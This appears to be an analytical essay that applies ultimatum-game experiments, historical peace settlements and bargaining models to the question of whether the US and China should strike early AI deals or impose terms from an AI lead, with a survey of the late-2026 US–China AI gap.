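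Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, went further in a set of Indian villages, where the largest sum was worth roughly a year's income. They designed the game to encourage low offers, because otherwise there would have been too few to study. Responders still refused more than a quarter of offers when the sum was about a month's income, according to the summary *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015). At the highest stakes they refused only one offer in 24. (With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as about 21 percent.)

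A government that faces invasion has far more to lose than a villager offered a share of a year's income. These results therefore suggest that governments will usually accept harsh terms when the alternative is ruin, as Germany did in 1919. But the villagers who accepted may have resented the offers as much as people playing for small sums do, and accepted only because refusing would have lost them too much money.

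Responders also care about what else the proposer could have done. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2003) let proposers choose between only two ways of dividing ten points. One option was always eight for the proposer and two for the responder, and the researchers varied the other:

| Alternative to the 8–2 division | Responders who refused 8–2 |
|---|---|
| 5–5 | 44% |
| 2–8 | 27% |
| No alternative | 18% |
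| 10–0 | 9% |

Responders were offered two points in every case, but they refused about five times as often when the proposer had passed up an equal split as when the only alternative would have given them less. People evidently judge intentions as well as outcomes, though some refused even when the proposer had no choice. Proposers can benefit from hiding their intentions. Güth and Kocher cite an experiment in which proposers could avoid finding out what the responder would get, and responders then accepted almost every offer.

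The obvious alternative for the Germans of 1919 was the peace they had expected, based on Wilson's principles. If states react as these players did, the same terms would have angered the Germans less had nobody led them to expect that peace.

How the proposer got the role also matters. Equal splits became much less common when researchers auctioned the roles or made the proposer whoever scored better on a quiz. A victor might likewise feel that winning earned it a larger share. The loser may accept a smaller share if it believes it lost fairly, but many Germans did not believe this after 1918.

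Anger at an offer can also fade. Güth and Kocher describe an experiment in which responders refused fewer unfair offers when they had to wait before answering. Time pressure made responders refuse more, though the effect disappeared when they played again. Governments usually have at least a few days to answer an ultimatum, so experiments that require an immediate reply may exaggerate how often governments would refuse.

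### When refusal barely hurts the stronger side

In the standard ultimatum game, a responder who refuses an offer of 20 out of 100 loses 20 and deprives the proposer of 80, so refusal hurts the proposer much more than the responder. A weak state that refuses a much stronger state's terms is usually in the opposite position, because a war might ruin it and do its opponent very little harm.

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999) proposed a simple model of fairness that shows how much this could matter. Suppose the responder dislikes each unit by which the proposer is ahead as much as losing $k$ units of money. If the responder gets a share $s$, the proposer is ahead by $1-2s$, so accepting is worth $s-k(1-2s)$ to the responder. Now suppose that refusal leaves the responder with nothing but lets the proposer keep a fraction $r$ of the share they demanded. Refusing is then worth $-kr(1-s)$, and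 the responder accepts when

$$s>\frac{k(1-r)}{1+k(2-r)}$$

In the standard game, $r$ is 0, and a responder with $k=1$ refuses anything below a third. If the proposer would keep half of what they demanded after a refusal, the same responder accepts anything above 20 percent. If the proposer would keep 90 percent, about 5 percent is enough. The responder dislikes inequality just as much as $r$ rises, but refusing does less to reduce it. A war that left the weaker side with less than nothing would lower the threshold further.

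Experiments partly support this reasoning. Güth and Kocher conclude that the ratio of one side's loss from a refusal to the other's can be crucial. But they report that proposers made fair offers even when refusal would destroy only part of the money, and that some shared even when the responder could not punish them.

Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues (2009) found that 30 to 40 percent of responders rejected unfair offers even when only they would lose money by doing so, compared with 60 to 70 percent in the standard game. The Fehr–Schmidt model can't explain this, because refusing makes the outcome more unequal. These responders may not have wanted to take part in something they considered insulting. A government with similar motives could refuse terms that a stronger state was sure it would accept, although the stakes in this experiment were tiny compared with those of a war.

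### Do diplomats and groups behave this way?

Most players in these experiments were students. In *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining*, Brad LeVeck and colleagues (2014) studied 102 policy and business leaders with an average of 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy. These leaders were more likely to refuse low offers than students or the general public, and those with more experience tended to demand more.

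That is the best available evidence that the people who negotiate for states care about unfair offers, or at least that they are used to demanding a good deal. But the leaders were playing for themselves, whereas a foreign minister who refuses an ultimatum risks other people's lives and can consult advisers first.

Discussing an unfair offer as a group may make people more willing to accept it. When Gary Bornstein and Ilan Yaniv (1998) had groups of three play the ultimatum game against other groups, the groups offered less than individuals did and were willing to accept less. A cabinet may therefore be less inclined than a single leader to refuse an unfair offer, though the groups in the experiment had no political rivals who might call them traitors for accepting.

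### What voters think is fair

Voters' views can matter even when the negotiators are calculating. Gottfried and Trager asked 2,500 American adults in 2012 about an imagined dispute with Russia over resource-rich territory in the Arctic. They randomly varied how the dispute ended and how aggressively Russia's leader spoke, and asked whether people approved of how the president had handled the dispute.

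Approval of a peaceful deal was 29 percent when the United States got none of the territory and 80 percent when it got half. It then fell to 66 percent as the American share grew further. If presidents cared only about approval, they would have no reason to demand more than half.

But approval also rose sharply, by 29 percentage points, between a 40 percent share and a 50 percent share. A deal for 40 percent therefore had about 51 percent approval. Compare it with a gamble that gives an 80 percent chance of half the territory and a 20 percent chance of none. The average share is the same, but the average approval is

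$$0.8\times 80+0.2\times 29\approx 70\ \text{percent}$$

A president who wanted to be popular would take the gamble. Fearon's model assumes that leaders do not like to gamble. If public ideas of fairness made them willing to, that could remove the bargaining range even if both governments knew each other's strength.

How attractive war looked depended on what the Russian leader had said. After moderate language, about 28 percent approved of a war the United States had won and 24 percent of one it had lost, and every peaceful deal was more popular than either. After a threat to take the territory on the battlefield, the figures were 46 and 18 percent. If $p$ is the chance of winning, a president could then expect approval from war of roughly

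$$18+28p$$

At a 40 percent chance of victory, that was enough to match approval of a deal that gave the United States 20 percent of the territory. A deal for 30 percent was more popular than war unless the chance of victory was above 81 percent. The increase in approval for a successful war came from Democrats, whose approval rose by more than 40 points, while Republicans' approval hardly changed.

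These results probably apply better to a dispute between two strong powers than to a defeated state. Neither country in the story had a prior claim, so an equal split was an obvious standard of fairness. A loser asked to give up a province it has held for centuries may not see an equal split as fair, and a victor may not think the loser deserves half. Gottfried and Trager also acknowledge that people in weaker countries might react differently to threats from stronger ones. In the symposium *War Public References and Survey Experiments* (2024), Arena objects that some of the main results are consistent with models in which people simply want more.

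People who care about fairness can also disagree about what it requires. Powers, Kertzer and colleagues (2022), in *What's Fair in International Politics?*, distinguish equality, in which everyone gets the same, from equity, in which people get what they deserve for their contributions. They found that Americans differ in which one they emphasize and that this affects their views on foreign policy. Brutger and Rathbun (2020), in *Fair Play?*, found that both ideas strongly influence support for trade agreements. They describe Americans' concern for fairness as "myopic", meaning that people are much more sensitive to unfairness when their own side suffers it.

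Victors and losers may therefore both be sincere when they call opposite terms fair. In 1919 many people in the Allied countries thought it fair for Germany to pay for the damage it had caused, while many Germans thought it unfair to pay alone for a war they blamed on several governments.

### Bargaining when power changes

Few laboratory games include a change in power, which was the main threat to settlements in Werner's study. *Fair is Fair* (Kertzer and Rathbun 2015) uses one that does. The responder was stronger in the first round. If the responder accepted the first offer, there was a 50 percent chance of another round, in which the proposer was stronger.

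Kertzer and Rathbun first sorted the players by asking them to choose among ways of sharing points with a stranger. "Prosocials" mostly chose equal shares, while "proselfs" mostly tried to get more for themselves or to get further ahead. In the first half of the experiment, both types started by offering between five and six points. When proposers became stronger, prosocials cut their offers by an average of 3.6 points and proselfs by 4.1, according to the appendix, which covers 1,443 first-round observations and 520 later ones. The difference between the two cuts fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Most of the generosity in both types' early offers therefore seems to have come from the proposers' weak position.

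Whether bargaining failed depended more on the responder's character than on the proposer's. Responders accounted for about two-thirds of the variation due to differences between players in the first round, and 95 percent in later rounds. Kertzer and Rathbun also found that prosocial players stopped being generous when their partners were consistently selfish.

Archival research on diplomacy between Britain, France and Germany in the 1920s and 1930s accompanied the experiment. British Labour governments generally behaved like prosocials. The one major exception came at a 1929 conference on the Young Plan, where the finance minister, Philip Snowden, demanded a larger British share of Germany's reparations and ignored instructions to consult the cabinet if he met resistance. It is hard to infer a government's values from a few negotiations, but the case shows that an individual negotiator can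 change how a state bargains.

The chance of meeting again can make these problems worse, although in many games it increases cooperation because each player can punish the other for cheating. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested the commitment problem in a game where bargaining strength shifts and a long future should make agreement harder.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two players divide 10 points in each round. The player who is stronger now could fight for an average of 6 points in this and every later round. If that player makes a deal instead, the other can hand over all 10 points now but will give only 2 a round later, after becoming stronger. If the chance of another round is always $\delta$, the stronger player fights when

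$$\frac{6}{1-\delta}>10+\frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Fighting is worth more than the best deal whenever $\delta$ is above 0.5. At 0.3, fighting is worth about 8.6 points and the best deal about 10.9. At 0.7, fighting is worth 20 and the best deal less than 15. Tingley's experiments supported the prediction that bargaining fails more often when the game is likely to continue.

The players in this example need not care about fairness, so a refusal, whether by a player in such a game or by a real government, is not necessarily a sign of resentment.

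### Fair procedures and lasting agreements

In *Distributive Justice and the Durability of Peace Agreements* (2011), Daniel Druckman and Cecilia Albin examined sixteen peace agreements from civil wars in the early 1990s. They recorded how central four principles of fairness (equality, proportionality, compensation and need) were to each agreement, and rated how well the agreement held over five years. Difficult conditions, such as a very hostile conflict, did less harm to agreements in which these principles were central. Equality accounted for most of this effect.

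In *Equality Matters* (2012), Albin and Druckman also looked at the fairness of the negotiations. Fair procedures tended to go with terms based on equality, and agreements with such terms lasted longer, whether or not the parties differed in power. Terms based on other principles did not have the same association with durability. Fair talks therefore seem to help mainly when they lead to equal terms. If so, consulting the loser about harsh terms may do little to make them acceptable.

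Sixteen agreements are too few to rule out a selection effect, since parties that already trust each other may be more willing to write equal terms. All of the agreements also came from civil wars and involved negotiation, so they can't show how dictated terms would have done in the same conflicts.

Psychologists have found that giving people a say changes how they judge a decision even if it does not change the result. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) let some participants give their opinion before a decision about their work and others only afterwards, when it could no longer affect the decision. Both groups thought the procedure fairer than did people who had no chance to speak. By that logic, the Allies might have reduced German anger in 1919 by holding face-to-face talks, even if they had conceded nothing, though Germans who thought the procedure fairer might still not have accepted the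 terms.

### Accepting terms and undermining them later

The standard ultimatum game ends when the responder accepts, but a victor still needs the defeated state to comply. Germany accepted the Treaty of Versailles, which is all the game would have recorded, and then spent years avoiding reparations. Refusals in the laboratory show that people will give up money to punish unfairness, but not whether people who accept under pressure will later break the agreement.

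Some experiments come closer because they let people resist after the terms are set. Güth and Kocher mention studies in which an employer offers a contract and a worker who accepts it then chooses how hard to work. They also cite the power-to-take game, in which one player claims part of another's income. The second player cannot refuse but can destroy some of the income before the first player collects it. Neither design compares dictated terms with negotiated ones after a shift in power.

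A better test would have two stages. In the first, some pairs would negotiate a division, and in other pairs one player would dictate it. Each dictated division would copy one that a negotiating pair had reached, so that only the origin of the terms differed. Refusal would have to be impossible or carry a very large penalty in both groups. Otherwise the angriest people would refuse and drop out, which would make dictated terms look safer than they are.

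The second stage would take place some weeks later. The researcher would make half of the weaker players stronger, chosen at random, and let everyone either keep the terms or pay to challenge them. The result would be four rates of challenge:

| | Power unchanged | Weaker player becomes stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated terms | $a$ | $b$ |
| Dictated terms | $c$ | $d$ |

The difference $c-a$ would measure how much dictating the terms matters while power stays the same, and $d-b$ how much it matters after the weaker player recovers. If $d-b$ were much larger than $c-a$, people would be holding a grievance until they were strong enough to act on it. If both differences were close to zero, people would be responding to the division and the balance of power rather than to who wrote the terms. To detect a rise in challenges from 20 to 30 percent with reasonable confidence, the experiment would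 need about 290 pairs in each of the two groups being compared.

In some pairs, a new player could replace the one who accepted the terms, as a new government replaces the one that signed a treaty. Researchers have already run games across generations of players. In one that Güth and Kocher cite, players advised their successors, and offers became more similar. Here, the replaced player could pass on a grievance along with the terms, or the new player could feel free to break an agreement that someone else had made.

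## Early bargains and terms set from an AI lead

Governments that expect AI to change the balance of power could agree on terms now, while nobody knows who will be ahead, or one of them could build a lead first and bargain from it. Most people who write about this choice have the United States and China in mind. The choice matters most if the AI leader (the state or coalition with the most capable AI systems) could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals and keep doing so.

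### Bargaining from strength

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that an "entente" of democracies build such a lead. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes the main passage. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority, and it would share AI's benefits with countries that supported its strategy. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme through which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. As more countries joined, the coalition's adversaries would become isolated and would eventually be better off agreeing to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits".

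The adversaries would get something under this plan but have little say in the terms, so the result would be closer to an imposed settlement than a negotiated one. The offer combines benefits with a credible threat, as Toft recommends for civil wars.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, makes a similar case. It calls a lead over the Chinese Communist Party a "fundamental prerequisite" for getting favourable terms from authoritarian states. Anthropic wants the United States to tighten its controls on AI chips, stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones, and promote American AI abroad. It thinks these policies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would give the United States more leverage over China on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. Anthropic expects that if China were close behind, companies would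 feel pressure to skip safety measures and governments would hesitate to regulate them.

Anthropic also supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and thinks they are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large. Democracies would set the rules for AI, but the paper doesn't specify what China would have to accept or what it would get in return. That is a serious gap if the terms are meant to last, because a rival's willingness to keep them depends on what it would lose by breaking them.

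An AI lead of a year or two might not let anyone dictate terms to a state with nuclear weapons. In that case, the deal could be negotiated but one-sided, like the treaty France signed in 1871.

### Chinese responses

Anthropic published its paper in the middle of President Trump's visit to China (The Decoder, *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, 2026). Within a week, Tang and Hu's *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests* (2026) dismissed it as an attempt to protect the company's profits. Their comment appeared in Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, which published a longer article in June, *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026). That article called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and complained that Anthropic had recommended containment instead of dialogue,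 which it attributed to worry about cheaper Chinese models. Neither article describes terms that China might accept.

Criticism has also come from outside China. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, a newsletter about Chinese AI, accuses Anthropic of treating its beliefs about the competition as doctrine.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities but also asked the American government not to sell powerful chips to China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry rejected the plan as a Cold War script.

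Public statements like these are weak evidence of what China would accept in private. But Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib wants the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. A leader could thus use its strength to start negotiations but not to take most of the gains.

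### Agreeing before anyone has won

The research organisation Forethought argues for an early deal in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). In its example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both value resources logarithmically, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

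If the United States has a probability $p$ of winning, the gamble is worth as much to it as a guaranteed

$$10^{4p}$$

units. At even odds that is only 100 units, while an equal split would give each side 5,000. The table shows how the possible gains from a deal change with the odds:

| American chance of winning | Least the United States would accept | Least China would accept | Units left to bargain over |
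|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both sides prefer an equal split to the gamble if the American chance of winning is between about 0.08 and 0.92. Outside that range, a deal is still possible, but it has to favour the likely winner.

In this model, the two sides have less to gain from a bargain the longer they wait. Suppose the odds are even today, and next year's news will raise one side's chance to 95 percent. Neither side knows which one it will be, but the amount left to bargain over will fall from 9,800 units to 3,689 either way. Forethought shows that the gains shrink over time, on average, from any starting odds. The side that is ahead may still want to hold out for better terms, so the other side might have to offer it a larger share to get it to sign early.

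In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) reach a similar conclusion by imagining a ten-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should probably run if the opponent has all ten miles to go, but two runners who start together should call off the race. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint AI laboratory, with an American and a Chinese chief executive and equal shares of profit and control, so that both countries would get the most powerful systems at about the same time.

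The size of the gains in Forethought's example depends heavily on how governments value resources. A government that valued each unit equally would consider its even chance worth 5,000.5 units and would turn down 5,000. The two sides would also have to agree on the odds, and this would be difficult if each kept its best AI systems secret and had an incentive to exaggerate what they could do. Fearon's account of Russia and Japan before 1904 describes the same problem.

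The bargains the two governments have made are much smaller. In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also planned to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In November they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these measures divides future resources or limits how powerful either side can become.

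### What would stop the winner from breaking the deal?

The main objection to an early deal is the commitment problem, since the side that later pulls ahead could break the deal. In Forethought's example, a side that already has 5,000 units under the deal could try to take all 10,000, at the risk of ending up with 1. With the same logarithmic values, the attempt is worthwhile only if it is more than 92.5 percent likely to succeed. A small chance of effective retaliation would therefore protect the deal, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage would have little retaliation to fear.

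One of several remedies Forethought considers is for both sides to grow in proportion and to retaliate against small violations before they become large ones. This works only if each side can observe the other's growth, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about the future. The Soviet Union and the United States used satellites and inspections to check some of their arms agreements, and limited missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. But a state might be able to develop the technology for a decisive AI advantage in secret, and retaliation could be impossible by the time its rival noticed.

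AI systems might also enforce the deal. Each side could install systems that would retaliate if the other violated the terms, or damage its own assets if it broke them. Each would then have to verify that the other's system worked as promised, which could be as hard as verifying the original deal. The two sides could also jointly build a military force controlled by AI systems that both had designed. Historically, an enforcer strong enough to restrain great powers would also have been worth capturing. Forethought hopes that AI systems could be harder to corrupt, but nobody has tested this at anything close to the necessary scale.

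Finally, the two sides could limit a deal to the resources they expect to use in the next twenty years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after thirty years, which may have helped countries sign it before they knew what Antarctica was worth. But if one side is much stronger when an AI deal expires, it can demand better terms. Both sides would know this, so they might race to be stronger by the deadline, and the first deal could collapse before then. Forethought is unsure whether any of these methods would work but is "more hopeful than not".

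A different kind of early bargain would prevent the power shift instead of dividing its results. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations and require monitoring of those above $10^{22}$. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues care more about avoiding human extinction than about dividing power fairly, but their plan also illustrates Chadefaux's idea that states can bargain over the shift itself. They acknowledge that it would give up the American lead and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

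### Promises from the AI leader

An AI leader could also keep its lead and promise not to abuse it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper presents this reassurance as a way for the United States to protect itself, because a frightened rival might attack before the American lead became decisive.

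Patell and Guest identify two problems with such promises. The power-shift problem is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today might matter very little once AI had made the country far richer and stronger. In their model, a promise backed by a penalty restrains an aggressive government only if the penalty is at least as large as the government's gain from domination. Spending money in advance to signal good intentions doesn't help, because an aggressive government would spend it too if that kept its rivals from attacking.

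The type-shift problem is that the government's intentions may change. New leaders may take office, or the same leaders may become more aggressive once domination is possible. Suppose a rival would lose $c$ in a preventive war and $V$ if the AI leader overran it, and let $p$ be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive. The rival prefers not to attack if

$$p\le\frac{c}{V}$$

If the war would cost it 20 and domination would cost it 100, it can tolerate a risk of up to 20 percent.

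This version of the model assumes that the AI leader is certain to gain a decisive advantage. A real rival would probably be much less sure. If it thought there was an even chance that such an advantage was possible, and an even chance that the leader would get it if so, the condition would become

$$0.5\times0.5\times p\le\frac{20}{100}$$

The rival could then tolerate up to an 80 percent chance that the leader would turn aggressive. These numbers are invented, but they show why Patell and Guest think uncertainty makes reassurance easier. The rival might also expect to catch up eventually, and then the leader's promises would only have to hold until that point.

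But the uncertainty may not last. If AI progress makes a decisive advantage look more likely, a promise that reassures a rival one year may not reassure it the next.

Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures, such as regular diplomacy, more congressional oversight of the use of force, and instructions for American AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. They also discuss stronger and more speculative measures, such as the United States keeping many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and using them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. It is hard to know how many chips would be enough, and a country with a decisive advantage might be able to take them back by force. Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, though rivals would need to verify that the United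 States had not built others without this restriction.

Historical cases support their concern about changing intentions. Hitler did not feel bound by the terms an earlier German government had accepted at Locarno, and the Senate never approved the American promise of 1919 to defend France. Ikenberry describes victors who bound themselves after major wars. They faced the same difficulty, but their rivals were no longer free to attack them.

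### The risk of an attack before the lead is secure

A leader that builds a lead before it bargains must first get through a period when rivals can see the lead growing and still have time to stop it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that this danger follows from the usual argument for racing. If the first country to build superintelligent AI would gain a decisive military advantage, its rivals should see the project as a threat to their survival. They might attack data centres or chip factories, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991", which Katzke and Futerman quote, would do little to reassure rival governments, because the Soviet Union collapsed that year.

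Powell's condition gives a rough idea of when a rival would choose war. Suppose its chance of winning is about to fall from 50 percent to 5 percent. If it cares a great deal about the future, it should attack now unless war would destroy more than

$$\frac{0.45}{1+0.45}\approx 31\ \text{percent}$$

of what the two sides are dividing. A nuclear war would surely destroy more, which is a strong reason not to start one. A rival that expected to stop the project with sabotage might think the cost would be far lower. Patell and Guest note that analysts disagree widely about how likely preventive action is, and that an AI advantage may not be able to overcome nuclear retaliation at all.

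Anthropic expects an overwhelming American lead to deter aggression. Such a lead could do so once it exists, but there is still the danger of an attack while it is growing. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests.

An early agreement would reduce the danger if it convinced both sides that neither was about to gain a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman think verification could make this possible, because each state would prefer mutual restraint to a race if it could trust the other to hold back. A deal that only promised each side half of future resources would be less reassuring, since a state that expected to fall behind would still have to trust the winner to hand over its half.

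### Which terms would last longer?

In Fearon's model, if each side would lose a tenth of what is at stake by fighting, an equal split holds only while each side's chance of winning is between 40 and 60 percent. Outside those limits, one side would prefer war, so the split is no longer in the bargaining range. If AI is likely to give one side a 95 percent chance of winning, an equal split signed today would soon fall outside that range, whichever side gained the advantage. Terms set by the leader would be inside the range at first but would become unstable if its advantage shrank.

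An early deal on shares alone therefore looks fragile unless AI-based enforcement works much better than past guarantees between great powers. An early deal that also kept power roughly balanced could last much longer, but it would require close monitoring, and the leading country would have to give up part of its lead.

Supporters of each approach can cite some of the historical and experimental evidence:

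| Finding | Which approach it favours | Why it may not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Peace between states lasted longer after imposed settlements | Terms set from a lead | Selection effects; an AI leader may not have won a war first |
| Ceasefires lasted longer when one side had consistently won the battles | Terms set from a lead | If nobody has fought with the new systems, the two sides may disagree about who would win |
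| Germany broke the terms it had agreed to at Locarno | Terms set from a lead | It had broken imposed terms too |
| Peace tends to fail when relative power changes | An early deal that limits the change | An early deal on shares alone has the same weakness |
| Civil war settlements with an outside guarantee held | An early deal with a guarantor | No outside power could easily restrain both the United States and China |
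| Equal terms lasted longer in sixteen civil war agreements | An early deal | Small sample, with no dictated terms to compare |
| Chinese resentment of the unequal treaties grew over time | An early deal | The treaties still lasted for decades |

The table leaves out some combinations of the two approaches. An AI leader could offer a rival more than the rival's current strength would require, as the victors did with France after 1815 and Britain did with Japan in 1894. The rival would probably value the offer more if it came before the lead began to shrink, since it might then see the offer as voluntary rather than forced by the leader's weakening position.

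## Whether a lasting AI lead would make imposed terms enforce themselves

Dictated terms tend to fail once the loser recovers or the victor stops enforcing them. An AI leader might hope to avoid both problems, because its advantage could keep growing and its AI systems could watch for violations at little cost. The argument runs as follows:

1. Imposed settlements have failed when the state enforcing them grew weaker or lost interest.
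2. An AI leader's advantage would last and might grow.
3. AI would make monitoring and enforcement so cheap that the leader would have no reason to stop.
4. The weaker side would therefore always lose by breaking the terms, so the terms would enforce themselves.

Brest-Litovsk, Sèvres and Versailles support the claim about past failures fairly well. But strong states have also overturned terms they imposed themselves. Britain was still far stronger than China in 1856, when it went to war for more than it had won at Nanjing. Terms enforce themselves only if both sides would lose by breaking them, and the argument shows this only for the weaker side.

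### The American lead in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of general capability. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

Other measures suggest a smaller gap. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the gap between the best American and Chinese models has almost completely closed. *China narrowing AI gap with US*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily (2026), put the difference in October at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. These figures don't necessarily contradict Epoch AI's. When a test has become too easy, all the strong models get similar scores, so a difference of a few percent can represent months of progress.

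A single release can also change the picture. In April the US government's AI testing centre judged the newest model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, to be about eight months behind. Three months later Moonshot, another Chinese company, announced Kimi K3, and an article in Axios carried the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). That was an overstatement. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to the blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

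The American lead in computing power is much larger. By the estimates in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Stanford HAI reports that global capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year. If China's capacity grew at that rate, it would reach the present American level in

$$\frac{\ln(72/10)}{\ln 3.3}\approx 1.65\ \text{years}$$

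or about 20 months. Since Chinese models are only about seven months behind, Chinese companies have probably made up much of the difference in other ways.

One way for Chinese companies to get around US limits on chip shipments is to rent American chips in other countries. The US export-control bureau, BIS (2026), wants to prevent this. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies there.

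Another way is distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (Axios, 2026). In a Reuters investigation, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique.

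American countermeasures seem to be having some effect. The Chinese company Z.AI missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Both reports come from unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

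### Would the lead grow or shrink?

Anthropic argues that an advantage in computing power compounds. A company with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms. As AI systems do more of the research, the best models will also help build their successors. Patell and Guest also think a small early lead could grow into a much larger one.

Money and manufacturing could have the same effect. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, so they have less to spend on the next generation of models. Epoch AI also expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent as much by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips.

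A lead can grow in capability without growing in time. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a seven-month lead is worth

$$\frac{7}{12}\times 14\approx 8\ \text{points}$$

Suppose AI systems speed up research and the pace doubles to 28 points a year. If Chinese companies follow the same path seven months later, their lag stays at seven months, but the leader's advantage can grow to about 16 points in that time. The lead in time would grow only if Chinese companies also took longer over each step. The chip controls are meant to slow them in this way, which is why Anthropic thinks tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

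But several things could narrow the lead. Companies can find ways to need fewer chips. On 23 November Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and it says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion. Moonshot planned to let anyone download Kimi K3, which would give every other developer a new starting point. If spies stole an American company's best model, that part of its lead would disappear at once.

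A rival that obtained enough chips could also catch up quickly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the fastest construction of a frontier AI data centre so far took around four months. An American policy aimed at one Chinese company would not stop the others. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies and dozens of strong Chinese ones.

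Distillation can shorten a lead but probably can't reverse it. It doesn't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have warned that relying too much on it leaves developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. An American company could make distillation nearly impossible by keeping its best models to itself, but it would then lose the income that helps pay for the next ones.

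Overall, there is little evidence that the gap grows by itself. It has varied between 4 and 14 months since 2023, even though the United States had far more chips throughout. Faster research by AI systems or the new restrictions could change this, but the rule on remote access is too recent for anyone to measure its effect. Terms meant to last for decades would depend on a lead that nobody can confidently predict two years ahead.

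### Nuclear weapons and the power to refuse

A lead in models is also not yet a decisive strategic advantage. The leader has each new capability to itself for some months, and gains an advantage only if its army and industry put the capability to use in that time. Anthropic thinks the competition has no finish line, and that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it more widely.

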